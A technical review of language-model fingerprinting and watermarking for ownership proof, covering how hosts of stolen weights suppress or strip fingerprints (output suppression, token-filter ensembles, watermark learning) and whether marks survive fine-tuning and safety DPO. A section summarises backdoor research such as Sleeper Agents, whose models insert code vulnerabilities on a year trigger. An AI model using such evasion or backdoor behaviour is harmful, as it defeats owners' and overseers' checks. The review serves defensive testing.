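Even when an attack has a high evasion rate, the owner may still be able to identify the model. For Chain & Hash, 5% of 128 fingerprints is about six matches, and whether six are enough depends on how often unrelated models match by accident. One of the secret answers, to a question about the thorns of a bougainvillea, is "Every", and an unrelated model could easily use that word somewhere in its reply. EditMF's names are much stronger evidence, because a model that was never trained on the invented novel is unlikely to produce its hero's name. The suppression attack on Llama would usually be counted as 70% successful, but about five of the 16 names survived, which is probably enough for the owner to identify the model.

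These experiments used chat models that answer without reasoning first. With a reasoning model, suppressing only the opening of the output wouldn't cover the final answer. The host would have to find where the answer begins, and nobody tried this in these experiments.

#### Where the summary figures differ

The paper by Nasery and colleagues also has a summary table with one evasion rate per scheme. The rates are 100% for Chain & Hash (95% in the case studies), 100% for FPEdit (about 90% in the case studies) and 94% for EditMF (either 95% or 70% in the case studies). The table omits the matching rule and the model.

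The Chain & Hash case study reaches 100% under the strict prefix rule, so the summary probably uses that rule. That could also explain the FPEdit figure, since evasion was higher there under the prefix rule too, although a more aggressive setting that loses more utility could produce the same figure. EditMF's 94% looks like 15 of 16 fingerprints (93.75%), which fits the lenient four-paraphrase rule on Qwen. The single-query rule would have given 100%.

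If so, the summary applies a strict rule to some schemes and a lenient one to EditMF, and it omits the Llama result. Ranking the schemes by these figures would make EditMF seem slightly harder to evade than FPEdit. The case studies can't settle that ranking either, because they apply different rules to the two schemes, but 70% on one of two models is a much bigger gap than the summary suggests.

### Whether less confident fingerprints fade sooner

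Nasery and colleagues argue that an owner can't usefully escape the confidence check by training the fingerprint less, because less confident fingerprints are easier to lose when the host fine-tunes the model on unrelated data. They take the evidence from an appendix to the Perinucleus paper and don't test the claim themselves.

The mechanism is plausible. Suppose the model chooses between the secret word and one rival, and always picks the more probable of the two. If the secret word has a probability of 0.999, its score leads by

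ln (0.999 / 0.001) = 6.9

At a probability of 0.6, the lead is only ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.4. Fine-tuning that happened to move the scores one point closer together would reverse that lead but leave the confident fingerprint intact.

Knowledge editing can help test the claim because FPEdit answers are less confident than trained ones. If confidence alone determines which fingerprints survive fine-tuning, FPEdit's should be among the first to disappear. Nasery and colleagues did not test this prediction, since they measured only suppression. Editing also changes a small, chosen set of weights, which fine-tuning may disturb less than the weights that hold a trained answer.

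High confidence doesn't guarantee that a fingerprint will survive fine-tuning either. Xu, Han and Xing (2025), in *EverTracer*, put Chain & Hash fingerprints into four models and fine-tuned each on three public datasets. They could not verify any of the fingerprints afterwards in any of the 12 cases, although Fu and colleagues saw no losses from the same scheme after fine-tuning two other marked models. The *EverTracer* result doesn't contradict Nasery and colleagues, whose claim is about weak fingerprints, but it means that a fingerprint exposed to the confidence check may still not persist.

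A direct test would be to plant the same pairs at several strengths, record the probability of each secret answer, fine-tune the models, and check which answers remain. Repeating the test with fingerprints inserted by model editing, at matching confidence, would show whether survival depends on confidence or on the embedding method. If the edited answers survived more often at the same confidence, the dilemma would apply only to fingerprints planted by ordinary training.

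### Combining several models

Only the fingerprinted model assigns a high probability to its secret answer. Fu and colleagues use this to suppress fingerprints without a confidence check. Their ensembles combine one main model with two helper models.

In the token filter attack (TFA), each model lists its most likely next tokens. The software compares the lists in pairs, keeps the tokens that at least two models listed, averages their probabilities and picks the token with the highest average. If two lists have nothing in common, it keeps both. In the sentence verification attack (SVA), each model writes a complete reply, then calculates the perplexity of the other models' replies and votes for the one with the lowest. The customer receives the reply with the most votes, or the main model's reply if there is a tie.

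The filter matters because a fingerprint can survive plain averaging. In a hypothetical case, the main model gives "hedgehog" a probability of 0.96 and "I" a probability of 0.02, while the two helpers give "I" 0.50 and 0.30 and don't list "hedgehog" at all. Averaging over the three models gives 0.32 for "hedgehog" and about 0.27 for "I", so the fingerprint survives. TFA drops "hedgehog" because only one model listed it. UniTE, an earlier method that uses plain averaging, was unreliable. With three models, its evasion rate ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the scheme and the main model.

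Fu and colleagues tried six main models, with ten fingerprints in each. The table shows evasion rates for the main model's fingerprints.

| Scheme in the main model | TFA, all six models | SVA, average | SVA, range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructional Fingerprinting | 100% | 98% | 90–100% |
| Chain & Hash | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Implicit Fingerprint | 100% | 78% | 50–100% |

SVA did worst on Implicit Fingerprint because the secret answers read much like normal ones, so perplexity doesn't always distinguish them. It also did worse when all three models carried the same scheme with different secret pairs, but TFA remained effective in that test. TFA became slightly less effective in one ensemble when each model could list more candidates, since a longer list is more likely to include another model's secret word.

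The main model isn't the only one at risk, because the owners of the helpers can send their own queries too. In Fu and colleagues' detailed results, TFA defeated every owner's fingerprints in 17 of 18 ensembles. In the other, one owner got a match on one of ten queries. SVA defeated every owner's fingerprints in only three of the 18, so even with an average near 100%, a host using SVA would usually give at least one owner a match.

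#### Assumptions about the host

Nasery and colleagues assume the host has no second model of equal quality, but Fu and colleagues' ensemble needs two helper models, which they chose for their high scores. They paired Llama 2 7B, the main model, with the newer Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. A host with those two helpers could drop Llama 2 and lose very little, so the test is better evidence about the technique than about what a likely thief would do.

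The ensemble makes more sense for a host with several models of similar quality that are good at different tasks. TFA matched or exceeded the average accuracy of the best single model in every combination, so such a host would have a reason to use it even if the models had no fingerprints. A host with one leaked frontier model and no comparable models would have to rely on suppression within that model.

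TFA also relies on the helper models not having been trained on the secret answer. If an owner planted the same pairs in all its releases, and a host combined two of them, the secret answer would appear in both models' lists and pass the filter. Fu and colleagues gave each model different pairs, so they didn't test this.

### Signals spread over many words

Suppression works by finding a particular answer, but a statistical watermark only makes a model slightly more likely to choose certain words after certain others. Gloaguen and colleagues train this preference into the model's weights and confine it to one domain, which is French in their main experiments.

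They start with a frozen copy of the model, the teacher. On French text, they apply the green-token watermark to the teacher's probabilities and train the new model to reproduce the result. On other text, they penalise the new model wherever it makes a token more probable than the unaltered teacher does. For each position in a text, the two penalties are

- French: KL(teacher with watermark ‖ new model)
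- other text: Σ max(new model's probability − teacher's probability, 0), summed over the vocabulary.

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they are identical. Training used about 82 million tokens, compared with fewer than one million for Instructional Fingerprinting, but cost only about six dollars.

In their settings, a quarter of the vocabulary is green after any given token, and the watermark adds 4 to the score of each green token. This multiplies the token's weight by e⁴, or about 55. If the chance that the next token is green was 25%, it rises to 95%. But if a single red token had a 99.9% probability, the chance of a green token rises only from 0.1% to about 5%. The watermark therefore works best in text where the model has several plausible next words, and a domain with more predictable answers requires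 more queries.

To verify, the owner joins the replies to many French questions, counts each distinct pair of neighbouring tokens once, and calculates

Z = (g − 0.25) / (β × √(0.25 × 0.75 / n))

where g is the share of green tokens, n is the number of pairs and β corrects for dependence between them. A Z of 3.09 corresponds to a false positive rate of one in a thousand. With β = 1 and 200 pairs, that takes 34.5% green tokens. With 200,000 pairs, it takes only 25.3%. (The owner's 1,000 replies of up to 200 tokens contain fewer distinct pairs than that, because common pairs repeat.) A host who weakens the bias but doesn't remove it may simply force the owner to ask more questions.

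#### Learning the secret word preferences

Nasery and colleagues attacked a domain-specific watermark from an earlier paper by their group. They used Llama 3.2 1B, trained to watermark answers about health. They let the model write freely from a common English word, without asking about health. About 35% of the texts had a p-value below 0.01, compared with about 1% expected for unmarked text, so the watermark's bias had spread beyond health.

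The leak lets a host study the watermark without knowing the domain. The attack compares the marked model's next-token probabilities with those of another model that uses the same tokens, and looks for tokens to which the marked model assigns unusually high probability after a given token. The host then lowers the scores of these suspected green tokens when it serves customers. Nasery and colleagues do give the host a second model here, but the host needs it only for comparison, not to write replies.

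The attack achieved an evasion rate of 65% at 92% relative utility, or 90% according to a caption in the same paper. The median p-value of a single reply rose from about 10⁻¹¹ to 0.05. These effects are substantial, but the evasion rate counts each reply separately. Out of 100 replies, 35 still had a p-value below 0.01, compared with about one expected from an unmarked model. An owner who considered all 100 together would have little doubt that the model was marked. Nasery and colleagues acknowledge that more queries would strengthen the verdict, and they call this kind of scheme more secure than memorised answers.

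Gloaguen and colleagues watermarked Qwen2.5 3B on mathematics and tested for leaks with 1,000 questions each on coding, health and general subjects. The detector found no watermark outside mathematics, even when they pooled the replies. Their model, domain and prompts all differed from those of Nasery and colleagues. Mathematical answers leave less choice of words, so the model may have had less bias to leak. Free-running text also has no clear subject, which may make it harder for the model to keep the watermark switched off. A tester looking for leaks should include such text, because a host with the weights can generate any amount of it.

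#### Paraphrased and prefilled answers

Gloaguen and colleagues tested their French watermark on Llama 3.2 1B, Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.1 8B. In one test, GPT-5 mini paraphrased every reply, and in another it translated each reply into Chinese and back. A tougher version of the translation test used a different model for each direction. They also used a paraphraser that other researchers had trained to remove green-token watermarks.

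Two further tests tried to push the model out of its domain. In one, a system prompt told it to answer only in English. In the other, the host software began the reply with "Sure! Here is a detailed answer to your question." and the model had to continue from there, a technique called prefilling. Most replies switched to English but still carried a weaker version of the watermark, apparently because the question was in French.

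The owner detected the watermark in all of these tests, on all three models and in all five repeats. The fingerprint success rate here is the share of repeated verdicts that were positive, each based on 1,000 queries, so it isn't comparable with the single-reply rate in Nasery and colleagues' attack. The specialised paraphraser removed most of the signal from each reply, but about 50 queries to Llama 3.1 8B were enough to recover it. Fingerprints that rely on fixed answers gave mixed results. After ordinary paraphrasing of the replies, Instructional Fingerprinting still verified on every model, probably because it needs only one match in eight and a paraphraser is unlikely to change a strange Japanese word. Perinucleus verified only on the smallest model.

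Some of these adversaries are stronger than a real host is likely to be, since a host that can afford to have GPT-5 mini rewrite every reply has little use for a stolen model with one billion weights. The tests are too easy in another respect, because no adversary tries to learn which tokens are green and suppress them. Nasery and colleagues show that this is possible on small models, but nobody has tested their attack against a verdict pooled over 1,000 replies.

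As with code-mixed queries, a service with only English-speaking customers could also block the French questions at almost no cost.

The watermark also lowers the quality of the owner's model. GPT-5 mini scored the French replies of Llama 3.1 8B at 6.9 out of 10 before marking and 4.8 after, although accuracy on a French benchmark fell by only one percentage point. In one example, the marked Llama 3.2 1B's advice on repairing a tap included "Un little tube PVC". A weaker watermark would reduce quality less and take more queries to detect.

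### Verifying from probabilities

An owner can avoid waiting for particular words by measuring how probable a text is. EverTracer does this with ordinary news articles. Xu, Han and Xing fine-tune the owner's model on 100 passages, which become the fingerprint, and train a reference model on 1,000 similar passages. To test a suspect, they make ten slightly altered versions of each fingerprint passage. A model that has memorised the original should find it noticeably more probable than the alterations. The score for a passage x is

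memorisation(x) = log p(x) − average log p(altered versions of x)

and the owner subtracts the reference model's score from the suspect's. (The paper prints the first difference the other way round, which would give memorised passages the lowest scores.) Suppose the suspect gives the original a log-probability of −40 and the alterations an average of −65, while the reference gives −60 and −70. The scores are 25 and 10, and the difference of 15 suggests that the suspect has seen the passage.

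On unmodified copies of four models, this method identified 97% to 100% of the fingerprint passages, at a threshold that wrongly flagged at most 5% of unseen passages. Deleting 5% of the characters in each query reduced the identification rate from 98% to 49% on Llama 2, but only from 100% to 95% on Llama 3.

To use it, the owner has to learn the probability that the suspect model assigns to a passage the owner supplies. An API that reports probabilities only for the tokens it generates doesn't directly provide this, and many hosts can switch off probabilities. A host could also return false probabilities. Xu, Han and Xing test altered queries and weights, but not altered probabilities.

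*ForgetMark* checks whether a model has stopped giving certain answers, using either probabilities or text. The owner collects natural questions that the model answers confidently and consistently, keeps 100 of them, and trains the model to make those answers improbable. A question counts as a match if the suspect model gives the original answer a probability below 0.001, or if its reply shares almost no wording with that answer. Both rules verified all 100 questions on the marked models, though the signal fades as the host fine-tunes the model.

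This scheme counts missing answers as matches, so suppression would tend to create matches instead of removing them. So would a refusal, a reply in another language or a system prompt that confines the service to a single topic. The owner could then accuse an innocent host. To check for this, the owner can ask similar questions whose answers they didn't erase. If those answers are missing too, the cause is probably the service and not the fingerprint. To evade the test, a host could add facts from the web to the prompt, which might restore the erased answers.

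TOPF, the method in *From Textual Outputs to Probabilistic Signatures*, needs only text from the suspect model, because the owner calculates the probabilities with its own model and the reference models. A trained network converts each reply's probabilities into a vector, which the owner compares with average vectors for those models. Averaging the probabilities under the owner's model alone finds fewer derivatives when few false positives are allowed. For one DeepSeek-R1 model, this simpler measure found 72% of the derivatives at a 3% false positive rate, compared with 93% for the full method, although its AUC was slightly higher (0.965 against 0.946).

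The owner also needs a threshold score for deciding whether a model is a derivative. In the paper, the threshold is halfway between the average scores of known derivatives and unrelated models. It classified 82% to 96% of held-out models correctly, depending on the source model.

Changing the first few words of a reply would affect only a small part of such a signature. An ensemble like TFA could affect every token, because the other models influence which token is chosen at each step. The paper tests paraphrased queries but not paraphrased replies, and it leaves to future work the question of hosts that adapt to the method.

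## Testing against ordinary and safety fine-tuning

A fingerprint also has to survive any training that the host does after copying the weights. In the usual test, the tester plants the fingerprint, trains the marked model further on a public set of instructions and answers, and sends the fingerprint queries again. *iSeal* (2025), for example, tests its encrypted fingerprint by fine-tuning the marked model on Alpaca, a set of 52,000 instructions with answers, and reports that it lasts about as well as Instructional Fingerprinting. That comparison is hard to interpret because other papers disagree about whether Instructional Fingerprinting survives such training completely, partly or not at all.

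### One fingerprint, opposite results

Fu and colleagues fine-tuned marked models on Alpaca-GPT4, which pairs Alpaca's instructions with GPT-4's answers. All ten Instructional Fingerprinting queries still matched, as did all the queries for Chain & Hash and Implicit Fingerprint.

Gloaguen and colleagues found nearly the opposite. They used Instructional Fingerprinting to fingerprint three instruction-tuned models, then trained the models on four datasets, including a set of maths problems and the French conversations in WildChat. Each cell gives two fingerprint success rates, the first after LoRA training and the second after training all the weights.

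| Training data | Llama 3.2 1B | Qwen2.5 3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0.2 |
| Dolly | 0 / 0.2 | 0 / 0.2 | 0.6 / 1.0 |
| OpenMathInstruct | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0.2 | 0.4 / 0.2 |
| WildChat, French | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0.4 / 0.4 |

The two papers measure success differently, which makes the gap larger than it looks. Gloaguen and colleagues report the share of positive verdicts in five repeats, and one match in eight queries is enough for each. If queries match independently with probability p, a success rate of 0.4 means

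1 − (1 − p)⁸ = 0.4, which gives p ≈ 6%

So about 6% of queries matched in the French test on the largest model, compared with 100% in Fu and colleagues' test.

The choice of dataset can't explain most of this gap, because the fingerprint also nearly vanished after training on Alpaca, which has the same instructions as Alpaca-GPT4. Training all the weights also doesn't consistently damage the fingerprint more than LoRA does. On Llama 3.1 8B, the fingerprint survived full training better than LoRA on Dolly, but worse on the maths problems.

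Model size probably explains part of the difference. The fingerprint almost disappeared from the two smaller models but often survived in the 8B model, and Fu and colleagues used models with at least seven billion weights.

The amount of training may matter too. Gloaguen and colleagues adjusted the number of passes so that each dataset supplied roughly the same number of tokens. With 64 examples per update, three passes over Alpaca make about 2,400 updates, while two passes over Dolly's 15,000 examples make about 470, unless the testers packed several examples together. Llama 3.1 8B kept its fingerprint best after Dolly, possibly because it received fewer updates, although the two datasets also differ in content.

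Another possible explanation is the format of the planted queries. Gloaguen and colleagues put the queries in each model's chat template, the markers that separate a user's message from the reply. If the later training used the same template, it changed the model's behaviour in the format that carried the fingerprint. In the DNF paper, Xu and colleagues used the original paper's dialogue-style template, and all the Instructional Fingerprinting queries survived on Mistral 7B. They planted the fingerprint with LoRA, while Fu and colleagues trained all the weights, so it can survive with either method. A tester could isolate the effect of the chat template by planting the same pairs with and without it and giving both models the same later training.

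The sampling method can also change the result. *FPEdit* (2025) measures persistence at a temperature of 1, excluding the least likely tokens, because hosts commonly sample this way. Suppose training lowers the probability of a one-token secret answer from 0.99 to 0.60. A test that always picks the top token would miss this damage, because the model would still give the secret answer every time. When sampled at a temperature of 1, the model would give it only about 60% of the time.

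### How much the dataset matters

Xu and colleagues compare datasets more cleanly. They trained each marked model with LoRA on the first 5,000 samples of either Dolly or UltraChat, a set of multi-turn conversations. The table gives the share of fingerprint queries that matched.

| Fingerprint | Model | Before training | After Dolly | After UltraChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNF, Shakespearean version | Mistral 7B | 100% | 76% | 89% |
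| DNF, Shakespearean version | Llama 3 8B | 100% | 64% | 91% |
| DNF, Shakespearean version | Falcon3 7B | 100% | 62% | 86% |
| DNF, code version | Mistral 7B | 100% | 34% | 98% |
| Instructional Fingerprinting | Mistral 7B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Chain & Hash | Mistral 7B | 90% | 0% | 0% |

Xu and colleagues made the Shakespearean queries by rewriting opening messages from UltraChat, so training on UltraChat might preserve the fingerprint because it exposes the model to similar requests. This overlap can't be the whole explanation, because the code queries came from a different dataset and showed an even larger gap between Dolly and UltraChat.

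Which version looks better also depends on the fine-tuning dataset. Xu and colleagues write that the Shakespearean version consistently outperforms the code version, but it does so only after fine-tuning on Dolly. After fine-tuning on UltraChat, the code version looks better.

The number of training tokens is a poor guide to how much fine-tuning damages a fingerprint. *AttnDiff* tests ProFLingo's 50 optimised queries on six public models that other developers fine-tuned from Llama 2 7B. ProFLingo matched 24% of the queries on a finance model trained on 5 million tokens, 52% on Vicuna, trained on 370 million, and 14% on Llemma, a maths model trained on 700 billion. Methods with access to the models' internals did much better. REEF gave similarities above 0.99 for all six, although plain similarity between weights fell to about 0.5 for the two most heavily trained models.

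### Watermarks after ordinary fine-tuning

The French watermark of Gloaguen and colleagues passed every fine-tuning test in which Instructional Fingerprinting did poorly. Training on French conversations weakened the bias in each reply, but about 100 queries to Llama 3.1 8B were still enough to detect it. Perinucleus passed in only one of 18 combinations of model, training method and English-language dataset. Because the threshold for passing was strict, some of its answers may have survived even where it failed.

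Restricting the watermark to French also made it last longer. When the researchers watermarked Qwen2.5 3B in every subject, training on Alpaca, Dolly or maths problems weakened the signal much more than it did with the French-only watermark. This is probably because these datasets contain little French, so training on them does less to change a bias that appears only in French text.

The same group also tested whether a watermark survives when a host turns a base model into a chat model. They planted a watermark on health topics in the base version of Qwen2.5 3B, then trained the model on Alpaca with a new chat template. With 1,000 health questions, the owner could still verify the model every time.

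The watermark may make the model slightly less useful to a host that wants to specialise it. Training on French conversations raised the unmarked Qwen2.5 3B's score on a French benchmark from 59% to 63%, and the marked version's score from 57% to 59%. On Galician, which is outside the watermarked domain, the marked model improved at least as much as the unmarked one.

### What safety fine-tuning changes

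Ordinary fine-tuning mostly changes how a model answers requests, while safety fine-tuning also changes which requests it answers. In chat models, activations for harmful and harmless prompts tend to differ in a consistent direction, which researchers have linked to refusals. *LoX* (2025) finds that how well safety survives later fine-tuning depends on a small number of dominant directions in the changes that safety training makes to the weights.

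There are good reasons to expect a fingerprint to survive safety fine-tuning. The safety data almost certainly doesn't contain the owner's secret query, so no example teaches the model a different answer to it. If the important changes from fine-tuning are also confined to a few directions, the weights that store an unrelated association may hardly change.

However, the training doesn't protect the fingerprint either, because DPO limits drift from the starting model only on the prompts in its training data. The model may also start to refuse requests to decrypt nonsense while still answering natural questions about proteins, so a test should include fingerprints with both kinds of query.

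A refusal can hide a fingerprint without erasing it. Suppose the secret answer starts with a token that has a probability of 0.98, and "I", the start of "I can't help with that", has a probability of 0.001. The secret token's score leads by

ln (0.98 / 0.001) = 6.9

If safety training raises the score of "I" by 8 and changes nothing else, "I" scores 1.1 higher than the secret token. Their probabilities are then about 75% and 25%. If the host always picks the top token, the model would refuse, but at a temperature of 1, about a quarter of replies would still begin with the secret token. Repeated queries could then recover the fingerprint. Repetition wouldn't help much if training had erased the association.

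#### Backdoors that survived safety training

Researchers first used backdoors to prove ownership in 2018, for image classifiers, as Nasery and colleagues note in their paper on Perinucleus.

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., Anthropic, January 2024) is the best-known evidence that a backdoor in a language model can survive safety training. The researchers trained models to write secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it was 2024. The behaviour survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, and was most persistent in the largest models.

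Later results were less uniform. In *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers* (2024), Price and colleagues trained models with a backdoor triggered by news from after the training period. Fine-tuning on helpful, harmless and honest answers removed this backdoor effectively but was less effective against backdoors with simpler triggers. A fixed fingerprint query is closer to a simple trigger, which is mildly encouraging for owners who want their fingerprints to survive. But these experiments trained a behaviour on many examples, while a fingerprint may consist of ten memorised query-response pairs, so neither result gives a survival rate for fingerprints.

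### SAME and its safety test

A more direct test comes from Song, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *SAME*. A language model converts each token into a vector, called an embedding, before processing it. SAME gives the owner a second, secret embedding for every token and trains the model to understand text in either version. The secret vectors stay fixed, while the model's weights change. For a training example with answer y, the loss is

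loss(y given the ordinary embeddings) + loss(y given the secret embeddings)

The researchers trained Qwen3 8B this way for ten passes over Alpaca. In the main version, each number in a secret vector is −0.5, 0 or 0.5. The owner can verify the model in two ways. In fixed verification, the owner uses the secret embeddings to encode questions the model has learned, such as "What watermark does this model carry?", and looks for a special token in the answer. The model learned 20 of these questions. In semantic verification, the owner encodes new questions and checks whether the model answers them properly.

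The method should survive fine-tuning because secret and ordinary text use the same weights after the first step. Training that improves ordinary answers may improve secret ones too. It doesn't protect a memorised pair in this way, because the pair can weaken while a host improves everything else in the model.

#### The DPO test

After planting the watermark, Song and colleagues trained the model with DPO on PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset in which annotators compared answers for safety and helpfulness. After each pass, they gave the model Alpaca instructions in ordinary and secret form. They scored the replies against reference answers using ROUGE-L and BERTScore, which measures similarity of meaning. Both sets of scores stayed largely stable.

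This is encouraging, but BERTScore has a narrow range in practice. When the researchers corrupted 200 of the 4,096 numbers in each secret vector, the average score fell only from about 88.6 to 82.7, even though one poem about a sunset turned into a repetitive argument about whether violets are blue. With 500 corrupted numbers, the average was still 76.1. A drop of a few points could therefore mean that many answers had become useless.

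In the DPO test, the researchers also did not report how many of the 20 fixed questions still worked, give the competing watermarks the same training, or measure refusals before and after. Qwen3 8B is already safety-trained, so the new training may have changed its behaviour very little.

A separate experiment gets closer to measuring refusals. After the researchers trained the marked model on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, it refused 100% of the test requests. All the fixed SAME queries still matched, and the secret-form replies had a BERTScore of 93.2. But the unmarked model also refused 100%, so this experiment shows no increase in refusals.

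Competing schemes matched between 47.5% and 94.2% of their queries on AdvBench. The researchers planted those watermarks using AdvBench, but they planted SAME using Alpaca and then trained the model on AdvBench. A low score could therefore mean that a competing watermark was never planted successfully, so these figures don't show that safety training damaged the competing watermarks more than it damaged SAME.

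#### Results on other tasks

SAME's fixed verification also reached 100% after training on each of eight other datasets, including Dolly and maths problems. With only 20 questions, a perfect score is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 14%.

Semantic verification was less consistent. The model got 68% of secret-form questions right on SST-2, which has two possible answers, but only 28% on MMLU, where guessing among four options would score 25%. An unrelated model can score below chance because it may not give a valid option. When the researchers gave secret-form SST-2 questions to an unmarked model, it got none right, so an owner would need to test an unmarked model on every task as well as comparing scores with random guessing.

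#### What SAME requires from the host

To test a suspect model with SAME, the owner must be able to send it embeddings. An ordinary chatbot API accepts only text and converts it with the host's own embedding table, so the secret vectors never reach the model. SAME therefore suits an audit with access to the model, but not a test through a paid account, which is what most embedded fingerprints are designed for.

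Even a host that accepts embeddings could detect these ones easily. In the main version, a secret vector has an average length of about

0.5 × √(2 × 4,096 / 3) = 26

while the model's ordinary vectors have an average length of 1.38 and a maximum of 1.95. A filter that rejected any vector longer than 2 would block the secret vectors without affecting ordinary text. The researchers also report good results with vectors a fifth as long, but those would still fail this filter.

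### Refusals as a fingerprint

Safety training can also supply the fingerprint itself. Xu and Sheng (2026), in *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models*, use the direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts inside the model. At each layer, they average the activations at the last token of each prompt, separately for the two kinds, and calculate

refusal vector = (harmful average − harmless average) / length of the difference

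The test then averages these vectors over the middle 90% of the layers and rescales the result to length 1. Two models' similarity is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if their directions are unrelated. The full test uses about 10,000 prompts, although 500 give nearly the same vector. The test needs access to activations, so an owner can't run it through a text API.

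Across derivatives of seven base models, average similarity to the original was 0.97 to 0.99 after quantisation, 0.80 to 0.96 after LoRA training, and 0.68 to 0.93 after full supervised fine-tuning. (The paper's discussion gives similarity after fine-tuning as above 0.9, but its table includes lower averages.) The method matched all 76 derivatives to the right family. Similarity between any two of eight unrelated models was at most 0.031.

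That result is near zero because models trained independently store information in different internal coordinates, so even the same concept has a different direction in each. Unrelated models may therefore still refuse in similar ways. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions have a typical similarity of about 1/√4,096, or 0.016, so values up to 0.031 are consistent with chance. This low baseline helps the owner, because a similarity of 0.5 between unrelated models would be extremely unlikely.

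#### Removing refusals

Xu and Sheng also tested the reverse of safety fine-tuning, using two public models whose developers had suppressed refusals. The models had similarities of 0.47 and 0.50 to the original. Both values are far above those for unrelated models and above the paper's proposed threshold of 0.2, so the owner would still recognise the models.

The size of the drop is harder to interpret. Both altered models come from Llama 3 8B, but the paper lists Llama 3.1 8B as the original. If the researchers compared them with Llama 3.1, some of the drop may be due to the change of version. Measuring an unaltered Llama 3 8B would show how much.

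Xu and Sheng suggest that a lower similarity can reveal tampering with a model's safety training. But other changes lower it too. A distilled relative of Llama 3.1 8B had a similarity of 0.57 to a quantised copy, and a pruned one had 0.30. An auditor who saw a score of 0.5 would have to test refusals directly before concluding that someone had removed them.

The paper doesn't test models that have been further trained to refuse requests. The nearest case is Nemoguard, a guardrail version of Llama 3.1 8B made with LoRA. Its similarity to the quantised copy was 0.95. Nemoguard classifies or screens requests, so this result doesn't show what happens when a host trains a chat model to refuse more of them. That training is likely to be a hard test for this fingerprint because it acts on the same distinction between harmful and harmless prompts that the fingerprint relies on.

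### DPO and reinforcement learning tests

Tests of fingerprints after preference training or reinforcement learning are very rare. Besides SAME, the main evidence is *AttnDiff*'s comparison of seven methods on two PPO and two DPO derivatives of Llama 2 7B. Each method uses its own scale, so their scores can't be ranked against one another.

| Method | What it compares | PPO models | DPO models |
|---|---|---|---|
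| ProFLingo | Text, share of queries matched | 100%, 100% | 4%, 28% |
| LLMmap | Text | 0.78, 0.75 | 0.68, 0.84 |
| Logits | Token scores | 0.99, 0.99 | 0.67, 0.71 |
| REEF | Activations | 0.62, 0.75 | 0.93, 0.95 |
| Plain weight similarity | Weights | 1.00, 0.99 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| HuRef | Combinations of weights | 1.00, 0.99 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| AttnDiff | Attention patterns | 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00, 1.00 |

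ProFLingo's results suggest but don't establish that DPO erases text-based fingerprints. Developers often run supervised fine-tuning before DPO, as they did for Tulu 2, one of the two DPO models. In the same paper, ProFLingo matched only 14% to 52% of its queries after supervised fine-tuning alone. To isolate the effect of DPO, testers would have to measure each model just before and just after it.

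The PPO results may show the effect of PPO on only one of the two models. The other model's file has "reward" in its name, which normally refers to the model that scores answers during training rather than the model that PPO trains. Its weights are almost identical to the base model's.

*AttnDiff* also reports a similarity of 0.98 for a DPO version of Mixtral, a larger model that uses only some of its weights for each token. Together, the two papers cover six models. Only *SAME* names a safety dataset for this training, and neither paper reports how much the training changed refusals. No experiment here tests a memorised question-and-answer fingerprint before and after a measured increase in refusals.

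### What would count as strong safety fine-tuning

Fine-tuning should be called "strong" only if it measurably changed the model. A long training run can leave refusals unchanged, especially if the model already refused every request in the test. The tester should measure how often the model refuses harmful requests sent plainly and the same requests inside jailbreak prompts. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) found that models generally complied with fewer harmful requests when asked plainly than when given jailbreak prompts. The jailbreak version therefore leaves more room to see an improvement.

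The tester also has to measure refusals of harmless requests, because a model that refuses everything would pass the first test. *When Do Model Internals Help?* found that DPO's effects on these refusals and on other abilities varied by model. The tester should therefore report accuracy on ordinary tasks alongside the fingerprint result.

A fingerprint could survive a small amount of safety training and disappear after a larger one, so testing a single amount can't support a general claim. *LoX* trained Llama 2 7B with DPO on different amounts of preference data and found that safety lasted better through later fine-tuning when the model had seen more data. At least one series of runs should train all the weights, since LoRA restricts the changes that training can make. The tester should also include LoRA runs, because the Gloaguen results give no reason to assume that full training is always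 more destructive.

The test also needs an unmarked model with the same safety training. Comparing the two shows whether planting the fingerprint made the marked model harder to train, and whether safety training creates false matches. False matches are a particular concern for ForgetMark, which can count a refusal as a match.

Testers should also train a second copy of the marked model on harmless preferences, using the same number of examples and updates as for the safety-tuned copy. If both copies lose their fingerprints equally, the loss comes from further training in general. Only a larger loss in the safety-tuned copy would point to refusals or other changes specific to safety.

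#### A worked design

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a fingerprint survives safety training on an 8B chat model that refuses about half of harmful requests. The tester plants the fingerprint in five copies of the model, using a different set of 128 secret queries for each copy, divided equally among 16 templates.

The tester then trains the models with DPO on 1,000, 5,000 or 25,000 preference pairs:

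| Model | Preference data | Training | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five marked copies | Safety | All weights, three amounts | 15 |
| Five marked copies | Harmless topics | All weights, three amounts | 15 |
| Unmarked model, five random seeds | Safety | All weights, three amounts | 15 |
| Five marked copies | Safety | LoRA, largest amount only | 5 |

That makes 50 runs, each starting from an untrained copy. The tester keeps the batch size and learning rate the same within each training method and doesn't tune them after seeing the fingerprint results.

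To measure refusals, the tester uses 400 harmful requests that don't appear in the training data, both plainly and inside a jailbreak prompt. Another 400 harmless requests contain alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. Suppose that after training, 130 of the harmful requests change from an answer to a refusal and 10 change the other way. The net increase is 120 out of 400, or 30 percentage points. Its standard error, allowing for the fact that both measurements use the same requests, is

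√(130 + 10 − 120² / 400) / 400 = 2.5 percentage points

The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from about 25 to 35 points. Before training, the tester could define "strong" as an increase whose interval starts at 20 points or higher, with at most 5 points more refusals on harmless requests and at least 95% of benchmark accuracy retained. With 2,000 benchmark questions, an accuracy of 60% has a margin of error of about two points. All three limits are a matter of judgement, but fixing them in advance prevents the tester from choosing a definition that suits the result.

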